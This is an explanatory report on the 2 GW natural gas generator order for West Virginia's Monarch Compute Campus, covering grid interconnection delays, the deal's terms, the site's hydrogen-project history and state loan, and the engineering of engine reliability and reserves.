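# The AIP and Caterpillar agreement for 2 GW of onsite power at the Monarch Compute Campus, West Virginia

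## What is onsite power, and why do AI data centers want it?

On January 28, 2026, the developer American Intelligence and Power Corporation (AIP), the engine maker Caterpillar and the Caterpillar dealer Boyd Cat announced an order for 2 gigawatts (GW) of natural gas generator sets. The generators are for the Monarch Compute Campus, a planned complex of AI data centers in Mason County, West Virginia. According to Caterpillar (2026), they are to supply the campus directly, starting in 2026 and reaching the full 2 GW in 2027.

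Most data centers buy their electricity from a utility. Monarch is an example of onsite generation, in which the owner instead makes electricity where it is used. The industry also calls this behind-the-meter power because the generators are on the customer's side of the utility's meter.

### Power, energy and load

Power is the rate at which a machine makes or uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 1 MW generator running at full output for one hour produces one megawatt-hour. A million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh).

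The campus's 2 GW of installed capacity is the combined maximum output of all its generators. They would produce about 17.5 TWh a year if they ran at that level continuously. West Virginia's homes, businesses and factories bought 33.0 TWh from their utilities in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *West Virginia Electricity Profile 2024* (2025), so the campus could use about 53% as much electricity as the whole state buys. Actual use would normally be lower if the owner keeps some generators in reserve.

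A data center's IT load is the power its computers draw. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the building also needs power for pumps, fans and chillers, and a little more is lost in transformers and cables. A data center with 100 MW of IT load might need 125 MW in all. The quoted size of an AI campus can therefore differ widely depending on whether it refers to the generators, the whole building or just the computers.

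### Backup generators and generators that never stop

A generator set is an engine and an electrical generator built as one unit. Ordinary data centers have had them for decades for backup power. These sets usually burn diesel and run only during tests and blackouts.

The generator sets at Monarch are the main power supply and have to run day and night, which Caterpillar calls "primary, continuous-duty power". Fuel therefore becomes the largest running cost, the owner has to schedule maintenance around a load that never stops, and exhaust emissions that would be minor over a few hours a year become significant over 8,760 hours.

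A microgrid is a local power system with its own generators that can run without the public grid. It is islanded when it runs with no connection to the grid. Many microgrids stay connected and disconnect only in an emergency. Other developers use onsite generators temporarily until they get a grid connection. AIP and Caterpillar describe Monarch as fully self-supplied, with no need for new utility lines to serve its load. Data Center Frontier's *Nscale Expands AI Factory Strategy With Power, Platform, and Scale* (2026) treats Monarch as part of a wider move toward onsite generation as permanent infrastructure.

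### Why developers build their own plants

AI data center developers want onsite power mainly because a grid connection can take longer than building the data center. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by Google, cites estimates of 18 to 24 months to build a new data center and three to seven years to connect it to the grid. A developer who waits for the grid may have a finished building full of expensive chips and no power to run them.

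The delay costs far more than the electricity. Michael Thomas, chief executive of Cleanview, which tracks power and data center projects, estimates in *Bypassing the Grid* that an AI data center brings in $10 billion to $12 billion of revenue a year for each gigawatt. At that rate, opening 1 GW two years early brings in $20 billion to $24 billion. This is revenue, not profit, and the chips are very expensive, but it explains why developers accept generators that waste fuel.

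Demand for grid connections is also growing faster than utilities can build. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centers use about 4.5% of US electricity now and could use 9.5% to 15% by 2030 (reported in Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

### How a large customer connects to the PJM grid

PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid across 13 states, including West Virginia. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, gives the fullest recent account of PJM's procedure in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

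A developer starts by asking the company that owns the local transmission lines for a connection. That company follows its own rules in running engineering studies to find out whether its lines and substations can carry the new load. If they can't, it designs upgrades and explains at public meetings first why they are needed and later what it plans to build. PJM then checks that the new equipment won't cause problems elsewhere on the grid and adds it to the regional plan.

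Someone also has to arrange for power to flow over those lines. In West Virginia this is normally the customer's utility, since full-service utilities made all of the state's retail sales in 2024. The utility notifies PJM of the new load and amends its existing transmission agreement. A buyer without such an agreement must apply to PJM for new transmission service. Its request joins the same queue as requests from new power plants and goes through three phases of study, each with a decision point. The applicant pays the full cost of the minimum upgrades its request requires.

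Construction comes after the paperwork and is often the slowest part. *Speed to Power*, a Berkeley Lab study (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), cites American Transmission Company, which is outside PJM and expects to spend 6 to 18 months on planning and studies, then 18 to 60 months on building where the customer needs a line extension. Customers usually receive firm service, which means the utility must be able to meet their full demand in every hour of the year, so a shortage on only a few hot afternoons can delay the whole project.

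Brancucci and colleagues assume that major transmission upgrades in PJM take five to seven years, that the region has no spare generating capacity, and that a new power plant takes about five years to get through its own queue. A shortage of either transmission or generating capacity is enough to delay a data center. Of the six possible sites they studied in one PJM utility's territory, four lacked transmission capacity and all six lacked generating capacity.

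Waits for grid power near Monarch seem somewhat shorter than the worst national figures. The utility group American Electric Power (AEP) owns Appalachian Power, which serves much of southern and western West Virginia. A May 2026 slide in AEP's *Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee* (2026) lists a customer's request for 1,200 MW by September 2029 in Putnam County, which borders Mason County. AEP (2026) announced new high-voltage lines in March for a 10 GW campus at Piketon, in southern Ohio, and expects power to start flowing in 2029. Both cases suggest a wait of about three years. If AIP had asked for a grid connection in January 2026 and got power in 2029, its onsite plant would save it about two years, not the five that the worst national figures imply.

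That is probably the optimistic case for the grid. The Putnam County date is only the customer's request, and the Piketon date is a forecast for first power, with no promised date for the full 10 GW. The queue for service is also long. Appalachian Power alone had about 30 GW of requests at various stages of development in early 2026, according to New Project Media's *AEP doubles data center pipeline to 56 GW, discusses four active RFPs*.

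Regulators have spent much of 2026 trying to speed up grid connections. In June, FERC told PJM that its rules appeared unjust and unreasonable, in part because they contain no study procedure for large loads. In October, the commission rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power at times to large customers that had not brought matching new generation (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). On November 16, PJM proposed studying generators and large customers together and finishing in one year instead of two (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*). Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the combined queue would slow connections down. Even if PJM is right, its plan would shorten the studies but not the time it takes to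 build the lines.

### A faster grid connection as the alternative

A data center can avoid the wait for firm service without leaving the grid altogether. Brancucci and colleagues modeled a 500 MW data center that uses grid power when the grid has spare capacity and otherwise runs on its own batteries and generators or slows its computing. It also pays for new generating capacity elsewhere. At the constrained sites in the model, grid power was available more than 99% of the year, and the onsite equipment ran for only 40 to 70 hours. The data center reached full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than with an ordinary connection.

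This argument against building 2 GW of engines to run all year is strong in principle, but it depends on interruptible grid service, which PJM has been slow to offer. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create such services for data centers that share a site with generators, and Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* predicted that they would allow faster access. But FERC did not settle some of the rates and terms until June 2026, months after AIP placed its order. In January 2026, a developer could order engines with delivery dates, while the terms of interruptible service were still unknown.

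### Engines, turbines, fuel cells and solar

The most efficient way to make steady power from gas is a combined-cycle plant, in which a gas turbine drives one generator and the turbine's exhaust heat makes steam to drive another. Thomas found that the large turbines these plants need have long lead times and are mostly unavailable, so data center developers have turned to smaller equipment, including aircraft-derived turbines, refurbished machines and mobile units on trailers. Reciprocating engines, which use pistons, as car engines do, have been especially successful. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counts 22 manufacturers of onsite power equipment with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier.

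The efficiencies below are typical engineering values for the share of the fuel's energy that becomes electricity. Individual models vary.

| Technology | Delivery | Size of one unit | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocating gas engines | About 7 to 19 months from order, on Monarch's schedule | 0.5 to 20 MW | About 35–50% |
| Small and mobile gas turbines | Usually sooner than large turbines | About 25 MW on average at xAI's sites near Memphis | About 30–40% |
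| Combined-cycle gas plants | Long waits for turbines | Hundreds of MW | About 55–60% or more |
| Fuel cells | Usually sooner than large turbines | Often under 1 MW, installed in banks | About 50–60% |
| Solar with batteries | Batteries can take under 18 months to build | Small modules, any total size | Burns no fuel |

*Unlocking the Grid*, a study by the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, gives the 18-month figure for batteries. Land is the harder constraint for solar power at Monarch. Averaged over a year, panels produce very roughly a fifth of their rated output, so a steady 2 GW would take about 10 GW of panels. At a common rule of thumb of five acres per megawatt, those panels would need 50,000 acres, while the Monarch site covers up to 2,250.

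Though engines are neither the cleanest nor the most efficient option, developers choose them because factories can deliver them soon and the first few dozen can start generating power while the rest are still on order.

### How many data centers plan their own power

By mid-2026 Thomas had identified 59 US data centers that plan to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW. Cleanview's previous edition, which the American Public Power Association summarized, had listed 46 data centers and 56 GW. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* gives a higher total of at least 74 gas plants and 143 GW, which could emit 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. It counts gas plants dedicated to data centers, so its total isn't directly comparable with Cleanview's.

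Only about 2 GW of Thomas's 90 GW was operating, and roughly three quarters of that belonged to Elon Musk's xAI, at its sites near Memphis. Another 1.2% was under construction, 36% had permits, and the remaining 60% had only been announced or was in early planning. Monarch's first 2 GW would match all the onsite capacity now operating.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, expect onsite power to supply more than half of the data center capacity added each year by 2028. Thomas is much more cautious, and the record so far fits his view better. He expects about 3 GW of onsite power to be operating by the end of 2026 and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending mostly on permits and construction. He points to a 2.45 GW plant for OpenAI and Oracle in New Mexico, where the state blocked the gas pipeline, and a 400 MW plant in New Jersey that has struggled to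 get an air permit.

### The cost of leaving the grid

The main drawback of an islanded site is that it needs its own reserve. When a power plant on the PJM grid breaks down, hundreds of others can make up the loss, and customers rarely notice. An islanded data center has only its onsite generators. Some will always be out for maintenance and others will fail without warning, so the owner has to buy enough spares to cover both.

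The number of spare generators a site needs depends heavily on the size of each unit. A data center that needs 100 MW at all times could run on two 50 MW turbines, but losing one would halve the supply, so the owner needs a third and pays for 50% more capacity than the load requires. With twenty 5 MW engines, two spares add only 10% and cover two failures at once. Small engines make the reserve cheaper, but the site still needs one, so 2 GW of installed generators can support less than 2 GW of dependable load.

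## What did AIP, Caterpillar and Boyd Cat agree in January 2026?

AIP and its partners announced two signed agreements on January 28. Under a purchase agreement, AIP ordered 2 GW of Caterpillar's G3516 natural gas generator sets. In a strategic alliance agreement, AIP and Caterpillar set out how they would cooperate on maintenance and later expansion. The rest of Caterpillar's release, including the dates for supplying power, consists of plans and forecasts.

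| Item | What the companies announced | Status on January 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator sets | 2 GW, arriving from September 2026 through August 2027 | Ordered |
| Maintenance, parts and expansion planning | A framework for cooperation | Signed |
| Loans from Caterpillar Financial | Available "subject to customary terms and conditions" | Agreed in outline |
| Batteries | To work alongside the generators | Planned, with no order announced |
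| First power | 2026 | Forecast |
| Full 2 GW | 2027 | Forecast |
| Later expansion | 8 GW in all, with no date | Target |

### The generator order

The order is for equipment, not a finished power plant. The site also needs foundations, gas piping and the switchgear that combines the output of many small generators. The companies announced no construction contract for this work.

Deliveries were to take 12 months. If Caterpillar spread them evenly, about 167 MW would arrive each month and about 670 MW would be on site by the end of 2026. The companies expected the equipment to be ready to deliver power "within months" of arriving. They had at most four months to install and test the first generator sets if they were to produce any power in 2026, and about four months after the last sets arrived to reach 2 GW in 2027.

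That left little room for delays in shipping or permitting. Nscale, which agreed in March to buy AIP, gave the first half of 2028 as a later date for the full 2 GW (Nscale, 2026). In September, when deliveries were due to start, *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon* (Jenkins, 2026) reported that the site was about to move from ground preparation to building construction.

The batteries are meant to handle load swings, the fast rises and falls in demand when thousands of AI chips start or stop working at the same time. It is unclear whether AIP had ordered any. Marcellus Drilling News' *Huge New Data Center Coming to Mason County, WV* lists battery storage as part of the order, but in the release the companies describe an order only for generator sets. They don't name a battery supplier or give the batteries' capacity.

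### What each company does

AIP, the buyer, planned to own and run the power system and to supply large data center customers.

Caterpillar makes the generator sets and, under the alliance agreement, works with AIP to choose and adjust the equipment, plan later phases, and prepare for maintenance and spare parts. The agreement commits the two companies to plan together, but the release includes no order beyond the first 2 GW.

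Boyd Cat is the family-owned Caterpillar dealer for West Virginia, Kentucky, southern Indiana and southeastern Ohio. It has more than 20 locations, supplies parts and service, and rebuilds engines. The release names only AIP and Caterpillar as parties to the alliance agreement and does not identify the seller in the purchase agreement. Caterpillar normally sells through its dealers, so the seller is probably Boyd Cat.

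Caterpillar Financial, the manufacturer's lending arm, was to help AIP pay for the order through vendor financing, in which a seller or its affiliate lends the buyer money for the seller's products. The companies planned to match the financing to the deliveries, so AIP would not have to borrow for all 2 GW at once. But lenders usually want evidence that a project will earn enough to repay the loan, and AIP had not announced a customer, so the financing was probably much less certain than the order.

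### The undisclosed terms

The companies did not disclose the price, any deposit, the size of the loan or the terms on which AIP could delay or cancel. They also did not name a customer for the power.

A complete gas-engine power plant typically costs very roughly $1,000 to $2,000 per kilowatt, so by this rule of thumb 2 GW would cost $2 billion to $4 billion. That includes installation, so the generator sets alone would cost less, though strong demand may have raised prices. The Office of Senator Jim Justice called AIP's project a "multi-billion dollar data center investment" but gave no separate figure for the generators.

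How firm the deal was depended mostly on its cancellation terms. A "purchase agreement" could include a large nonrefundable deposit that would have made it very expensive for AIP to withdraw. It could also let AIP cancel cheaply, in which case the order was closer to a reserved place in Caterpillar's production schedule.

Data Center Frontier argues that Monarch is ahead of the many AI campuses that have only land, drawings and the hope of a grid connection, because it has named equipment and a phased schedule. This seems right, since AIP had dealt with one of the main obstacles, the wait for generating equipment. But it still needed money, permits and a customer.

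### Who was AIP?

Fidelis New Energy, an energy developer in Houston, and the investment firm 8090 Industries launched AIP in January 2026, the same month that AIP announced the order. The project is older than the company. In *Recent News about 8090 Industries*, the firm describes decarbonization as its flagship initiative.

Fidelis had been developing Monarch since 2021 and set up AIP to own and operate it, according to AIPCorp's *American Intelligence & Power Corporation Signs Agreement to be Acquired by Nscale* (2026). AIP's chief executive, Daniel Shapiro, and its other leading co-founder, Bengt Jarlsjo, had worked together for more than 20 years. They also founded Fidelis, and both had been managers at the infrastructure contractor Quanta Services, according to ENR's *Work Starts on $2B West Virginia Hydrogen Plant to Power Data Megasite*.

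Nscale later credited AIP's team with nearly a decade of experience in AI infrastructure. That is hard to reconcile with Fidelis's work in Mason County, where its main project as late as 2023 was a hydrogen plant. The team's experience in energy and construction is much better documented than any experience building data centers.

### The hydrogen plan

In December 2022, the state designated Fidelis's site north of Point Pleasant, the county seat, as a special industrial development district. In July 2023, the state and a Fidelis subsidiary, Mountaineer GigaSystem, signed the West Virginia Department of Economic Development's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2023). Shapiro signed for the company.

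The agreement describes a $2 billion project with a plant making 640 metric tons of hydrogen a day, a 75 MW power plant burning wood and other biomass, and equipment to capture carbon dioxide. A pipeline would carry the carbon dioxide to wells, mainly under state forests and wildlife areas. The agreement mentions data center operators only as one of several kinds of possible customers.

Hydrogen burns without releasing carbon dioxide, but making it from natural gas produces carbon dioxide, which Fidelis planned to store underground. The biomass plant could offset any that escaped, because trees absorb carbon dioxide as they grow and the plant would bury it instead of releasing it.

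A month later, the West Virginia Governor's Office (2023) described a much larger plan in *Gov. Justice announces Fidelis New Energy to build hydrogen project*. Hydrogen production would have four phases at about $2 billion each, with the first starting in 2028. The announcement also introduced the Monarch Cloud Campus, a group of data centers that would run on the hydrogen. They could eventually use 1,000 MW and cost more than $5 billion. With all four phases running, Fidelis would store about 10 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year and pay the state more than $100 million annually.

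Fidelis chose Battelle Carbon Services to drill a test well and prepare the storage permits, and signed a letter of intent with the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox to evaluate and develop the hydrogen plants. ENR also reported that 17 state and national groups had written to the US Environmental Protection Agency, doubting both the carbon storage technology and West Virginia's ability to oversee it safely.

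By February 2025, data centers had become much more central to the plan. Simms (2025) reported that Fidelis and Babcock & Wilcox would build a plant to power an AI data center campus on the site. The plant would use BrightLoop, a process that can make hydrogen from coal, gas or biomass.

Eleven months later, AIP ordered engines that burn ordinary natural gas. The release lists selective catalytic reduction (SCR), an exhaust treatment that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water, but no carbon capture. AIP kept the site, leadership and Monarch name but dropped hydrogen as the power source, at least for the first 2 GW.

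Justice, who was governor in 2023 and is now a US senator, welcomed AIP's announcement as the result of that earlier work. His office described the 2023 plan as a "data center and microgrid campus", which is only partly accurate because the data centers were at the time an addition to a hydrogen complex.

### The state loan

The state offered the hydrogen project a forgivable loan of up to $62.5 million. The Inter-Mountain's *Officials approve delayed Mason County project* (2023) reported that in August 2023 Justice urged the West Virginia Economic Development Authority to approve the loan. The authority approved it. At the meeting, environmental groups objected to the use of public money and questioned the level of oversight and whether carbon capture would work, according to The Dominion Post's *State officials announce hydrogen plant with big public investment*.

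The first $25 million was for work before construction. The state justified it as a match for money Fidelis had already spent, about $29.7 million according to an appendix to the agreement. More than half of that, $16.4 million, went to payroll, and about $253,000 went to options to buy land.

For the $25 million to be forgiven, Mountaineer had to drill a test well and apply for two kinds of permit within two years of receiving the money. One was a Class VI permit, which the US requires for wells that store carbon dioxide. The other was any air permit it needed as a major source, meaning a plant whose possible emissions exceed a legal threshold. Mountaineer had to receive the permits by the end of the third year, with an extension available if regulators were still reviewing the applications. Adams says in *West Virginia officials praise latest changing of hands* that Fidelis had to obtain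 air permits within two years, but the agreement required only applications by then.

The other $37.5 million would follow once Mountaineer met the conditions for the first payment. The state would forgive it if, within six years, Mountaineer employed at least 125 people at an average salary of $110,000 and, together with its affiliates, invested $2 billion.

The loan agreement limits the money to the hydrogen project, so the loan was not meant to pay for AIP's generators. The budget for the first payment includes seismic surveys, the test well, permits, and Fidelis's staff and overhead. Under the agreement's wording, AIP's spending on gas engines would probably not count toward the $2 billion target unless the state agreed to amend the terms.

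Fidelis might not have to repay the first $25 million if it gave up on hydrogen. Under the agreement, the state would forgive money already spent if the underground storage proved unsuitable, or if commercial or technical problems beyond the parties' control made the project infeasible. In return, Mountaineer would have to give back any unspent money and hand over its permits, well data and engineering work. Choosing to pursue a more profitable data center might not qualify, and the state would have to decide. Adams described the loan's terms in March 2026 but did not say how much the state had paid or forgiven.

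### Does the biomass permit belong to the same project?

In November 2025, the state issued an air permit for a wood-burning plant north of Point Pleasant. Tony (2025), in *DEP OKs data center-linked Mason County biomass site permit despite heavy opposition*, connected the permit to plans for data centers nearby. The link is indirect. The permit holder, MGS CNP 1, is a Fidelis subsidiary, as a handout from the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection confirms, and its plant closely resembles the biomass part of the 2023 hydrogen plan. In November 2025, another Fidelis affiliate was still proposing a hydrogen plant nearby.

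The wood-burning plant would not power the data centers, however. When state regulators asked about this, MGS CNP 1 answered in *WVDEP Questions and MGS Response* (2025) that the plant would use all its own electricity and have none left for the grid or a data center. Its normal demand would be about 40,000 horsepower, or 30 MW, more than half of it for capturing and compressing carbon dioxide. The plant would capture about 2,300 metric tons of carbon dioxide a day, and the company would earn its money from the carbon removal credits it received for this, which businesses buy to offset their emissions.

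According to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *Engineering Evaluation / Fact Sheet* (2025), construction was to begin in 2026 and operation in 2029, two years after AIP's target for the full 2 GW. The application covers only one natural gas generator, which is for starting up the plant. Its 3,000 horsepower (about 2.2 MW) is roughly a thousandth of AIP's order. The biomass permit was therefore for the earlier Fidelis scheme and does not allow AIP to run its engines.

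### How large is Monarch?

Published figures for the site's area and final capacity differ, partly because they describe different stages of the plan.

| Date | Source | Land | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | West Virginia Department of Economic Development | More than 1,000 acres | 75 MW biomass plant |
| August 2023 | West Virginia Governor's Office | No total given | Data centers using up to 1 GW |
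| February 2025 | Simms | 2,300 acres | No total given |
| January 2026 | Caterpillar | No total given | 8 GW |
| January 2026 | Marcellus Drilling News | 2,380 acres | 10 GW |
| March 2026 | AIPCorp | 2,250 acres | More than 8 GW |
| March 2026 | Nscale | Up to 2,250 acres | About 8 GW, planned for 2031 |

The 1,000-acre figure covers four properties for the hydrogen complex, and Fidelis planned from the start to add land elsewhere in the county for data centers. The later figures are within about 6% of each other. The difference may come from parcels that Fidelis considered but did not secure, though neither AIP nor Nscale has explained it. Adams uses 2,380 acres in the same article that quotes the speaker of the state's House of Delegates saying "up to 2,250". The 2,250 figure is the better one to use because both the project's seller and its buyer gave it.

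The best-supported figure for the campus's planned capacity is 8 GW. The 10 GW figure may come from adding the 2 GW order to the 8 GW target, but Nscale describes an expansion from 2 GW to about 8 GW, so the total already includes the order. The 1 GW figure from 2023 is not directly comparable because it measures how much power the data centers would use, while the later figures measure how much the generators could produce. In January 2026, the companies had announced no equipment for the 6 GW beyond AIP's order.

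## How can gas engines and batteries run an AI data center without the grid?

A data center without a grid connection has to generate exactly as much power as it uses at every moment. At Monarch, gas engines will carry the steady load, spare engines will cover breakdowns and maintenance, and batteries will cover the seconds when demand changes faster than the engines can follow. Engineers have used each of these methods for decades. This system is unusual for its size and its erratic load, which can jump by a large share of the total in less than a second.

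### How a lean-burn gas engine makes electricity

A gas engine works much like a gasoline car's engine. Each piston draws in a mixture of air and natural gas and compresses it, a spark plug lights the mixture, and the hot gas drives the piston back down. The pistons turn a crankshaft, which turns a generator, where spinning magnets push current through coils of wire.

The G3516, the model that AIP and Caterpillar named in January, has 16 cylinders with a combined volume of 78 liters, about 40 times that of a typical car engine. The complete generator set weighs 18 metric tons, according to Caterpillar's *G3516 1500 kW*. The engine turns 1,800 times a minute, and a generator with four magnetic poles produces two cycles of alternating current per turn. This gives 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), the standard frequency in North America. If the engine slows by 1%, the frequency also falls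 by 1%.

A lean-burn engine takes in more air than it needs to burn its fuel. An older 1.3 MW version of the G3516 runs on about 1.7 times the necessary air at full load, according to the data sheet in Swift Equipment's *Cat 1300kW G3516*. The extra air keeps the flame cooler, which reduces nitrogen oxides. The cooler flame also lets the engine compress the mixture harder without knocking, which happens when part of the fuel explodes too early.

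But the engine works well only within a narrow range of gas-air mixtures. Too much gas makes it knock and too little makes it misfire, so a sudden rise in load requires more air as well as more gas. A turbocharger supplies that air, but it needs a moment to speed up because it is driven by the engine's exhaust. In the older G3516, the pressure of the incoming mixture is 80% higher at full load than at half load. Diesel engines can inject extra fuel at once, so they usually pick up load faster than gas engines.

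### Which engine will Monarch use?

Caterpillar's published specification for the G3516 doesn't match the generator sets in the plant's air permit application. Caterpillar rates the G3516 with Fast Response at 1.5 MW for standby use, meaning the output the set can sustain through a blackout, usually for no more than a few hundred hours a year. The application, which Nscale's subsidiary Monarch Cloud Campus filed in April, lists 864 generator sets of 2.5 MW, each with a 3,513-horsepower engine, according to *Point Pleasant data center* (Ross, 2026). Those engine and generator figures are consistent, because 3,513 horsepower is 2.62 MW at the crankshaft, or 2.5 MW of electricity if the generator loses about 5%. At 1.5 MW each, 864 sets would produce only 1.3 GW.

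Caterpillar's 20-cylinder G3520 sets fit much better.

| Model | Output | Intended use | Time from start to load |
|---|---|---|---|
| G3516 Fast Response | 1.5 MW | Standby | About 7 seconds |
| G3520 Fast Response | 2.5 MW | Standby | About 10 seconds |
| G3520K HR | 2.5 MW | Continuous running | 4.5 minutes |
| G3520H | 2.5 MW | Continuous running | About 6 minutes |

Caterpillar describes the 20-cylinder fast-response set as "engineered for standby power". The 10-second figure comes from ForConstructionPros' *Caterpillar Rolls Out Cat G3520 Fast Response Natural Gas Generator Set* and applies to the version for 50 Hz countries. The times for the two continuous-duty models come from Caterpillar (2024) and include the time taken to connect to the grid.

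Monarch will probably get a version of the G3520. Nscale has since referred more broadly to Caterpillar's G3500 series, which includes both the G3516 and the G3520. Caterpillar could instead be supplying a more powerful G3516 that it doesn't yet advertise.

The difference matters because the January announcement describes one engine as both quick to start and suited to continuous running. Caterpillar normally sells sets that start in seconds for use in blackouts, while its sets for continuous running take minutes to start. Caterpillar has US certification to sell the G3516 Fast Response for non-emergency use, so an owner may run it every day. But that certificate covers emissions, not how long the engine would last at full output. An owner would normally have to run a standby set below its standby rating to use it all year.

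### Efficiency and heat rate

An engine's heat rate is the fuel energy it burns for each unit of electricity it generates. American engineers measure it in British thermal units (Btu) per kilowatt-hour, and a lower number is better. One kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so dividing 3,412 by the heat rate gives the efficiency.

The table compares the older G3516 with the G3520H, whose figures come from Caterpillar's *G3520H Gas Generator Sets*.

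| Load | Older G3516, 1.3 MW | G3520H, 2.5 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35.7%, about 9,560 Btu/kWh | 45.0%, 7,583 Btu/kWh |
| 75% | 34.4%, about 9,920 Btu/kWh | 44.2%, 7,728 Btu/kWh |
| 50% | 31.5%, about 10,830 Btu/kWh | 42.3%, 8,073 Btu/kWh |

At full load, the older G3516 burns 26% more fuel than the G3520H to generate the same electricity. Some of that extra energy is lost as exhaust heat. The exhaust leaves the G3516 at about 530°C and the G3520H at about 394°C. The G3520H is among the more efficient machines a developer can get quickly, and Monarch's fuel bill will be about a quarter higher if its engines perform like the G3516 instead.

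These heat rates also understate how much gas the owner has to buy. Engine makers usually use the fuel's lower heating value, which leaves out the heat that water vapor carries away in the exhaust. Gas suppliers bill for the higher heating value, which is about 11% more. On that basis, the G3520H needs about 8,400 Btu of purchased gas per kilowatt-hour.

Both engines lose fairly little efficiency at part load. The G3520H burns only 6% more fuel per kilowatt-hour at half load than at full load. This is useful at an off-grid site, where the operator can keep spare capacity spinning by running more engines than the load requires, each below its maximum output.

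More than half of the fuel's energy becomes waste heat. At full output, 864 engines like the G3520H would give off about 2.6 GW of heat through their radiators and exhaust, in addition to the heat from the computers.

### Keeping 864 engines in service

Continuous running wears engines out quickly. Caterpillar's data sheets for these models don't give maintenance intervals, which depend on the gas, the oil and the load. Mechanics typically change the oil and spark plugs in large gas engines every 1,000 to 4,000 running hours, overhaul the cylinder heads after 20,000 to 30,000 hours, and rebuild the whole engine after 60,000 hours or more.

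If each engine needed, for example, a routine service every 2,000 hours and a rebuild every 60,000, a fleet of 864 running nonstop, or 8,760 hours a year, would need about 3,800 services a year, or ten a day. Once the engines had aged, it would also need about 126 rebuilds a year, or one every three days. With 20 cylinders per engine, the site would have 17,280 cylinders.

Maintenance on this scale needs a permanent workforce and a large stock of parts, which helps explain why AIP signed a separate maintenance planning agreement with Caterpillar. Because the engines are small, Boyd Cat can rebuild one in a workshop while a replacement runs in its place.

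### What do the seven seconds cover?

Caterpillar said in January that the G3516 generator set can go from zero to full load in about seven seconds. On its product page, the company advertises the set as "Ready in 7 Seconds" and links this to NFPA 110, a US emergency power standard whose Type 10 category requires backup systems to restore power within 10 seconds of an outage. Barloworld Equipment, a dealer, says on its page *G3516 with FAST RESPONSE* that the set can accept its entire rated load in one step (a 100% block load).

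The seven seconds therefore seem to be the time an emergency start takes. An electric heater keeps the stopped engine's coolant warm. When the power fails, the engine starts and can take over the load about seven seconds later. At Monarch, this would be useful when a spare engine has to replace one that has failed.

It is much less useful for judging how a running engine follows a load that rises and falls every second or two. A running engine can respond to a small increase in well under seven seconds, but its turbocharger still needs time to build up pressure, and the frequency falls while the engine catches up. ForConstructionPros reports that the larger G3520 Fast Response meets class G2 of ISO 8528-5, an international standard for generator sets. That class allows a temporary frequency dip of roughly 10% or more after a large load step. A data center can't accept such a dip every time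 its chips start a new calculation, although a hospital can accept one during the first seconds of a blackout.

After an engine starts, its generator has to match the frequency and timing of the generators already running before the operator can connect it, which can take several more seconds. If Monarch gets continuous-duty generator sets like the G3520K HR, a spare will need minutes to reach full load, so the operator will have to keep enough engines running to cover a failure immediately.

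### The layout of the plant

The first phase consists of three H-shaped data center buildings. Each building has four power nodes, one for each wing, and each node has 72 generator sets of 2.5 MW. Installed capacity is 180 MW per node, 720 MW per building, and 2,160 MW for all 864 sets.

AIP's January order for 2 GW equals 800 sets of this size, 64 fewer than the 864 in the application. The companies may have rounded 2.16 GW down, or Nscale may have to order more, though they haven't announced a second order. Meadows (2026) reported in December, in *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers*, that the state's preliminary review of the air permit also covers 864 engines, so the number hasn't changed since April.

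Another 120 engines will do supporting jobs such as emergency power, pumping water to fight fires and heating the fuel gas. Six burn natural gas and 114 burn diesel. The diesel engines could keep safety systems and some cooling running if the gas supply failed, but they could not run the whole campus, because even if each were as large as one of the main engines, they would supply only 285 MW.

Nscale could open the plant one node at a time. Under the January delivery schedule, about 67 engines would arrive each month, slightly fewer than one node needs.

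### How many spare engines does a node need?

The power the owner can count on from a 180 MW node depends on availability, the share of time that an engine is ready to run.

Assume that each engine is available 95% of the time and that engines fail independently. The 95% is an assumption, not a figure from Caterpillar or Nscale. On average, 72 × 0.95 = 68.4 engines are then ready, with a combined output of 171 MW. The number varies from hour to hour, with a standard deviation of

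√(72 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 1.85 engines.

A cautious planner might count on only about 63 engines, or 157 MW, which is three standard deviations below the average. Under the binomial distribution, which gives the exact odds in this model, a node would have fewer than 63 engines available about 0.3% of the time, or 27 hours a year.

The 157 MW seems to be enough for each node. Nscale expects the first phase to host 1.38 GW of AI computing capacity. If that figure is the power for the computers alone and Nscale spreads it evenly, each of the 12 nodes has to supply them with 115 MW. Cooling and electrical losses might add 25%, for a total of 144 MW, which takes 58 engines. In this model, a node has fewer than 58 engines ready for only about a minute a year. The gap between 2.16 GW of generators and 1.38 GW of computing therefore looks like a reasonable allowance for cooling, losses and spares.

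The result depends heavily on the 95% figure. At 90%, an average of 65 engines would be ready, and a drop of three standard deviations would leave about 57, slightly too few. New engines can easily have a bad first year while mechanics find faulty parts and installation errors.

Shared faults are the larger problem. A drop in gas pressure would stop every engine that uses the same pipe. A software error or a short circuit in the switchgear could shut down a whole node, and very hot weather can reduce the output of all the engines at once. One eight-hour outage a year from such a cause would be about 400 times as long as the expected shortage from independent failures. A seventy-third engine would not prevent it, so the owner would benefit more from a second gas connection, separate control systems and switchgear that can isolate a fault.

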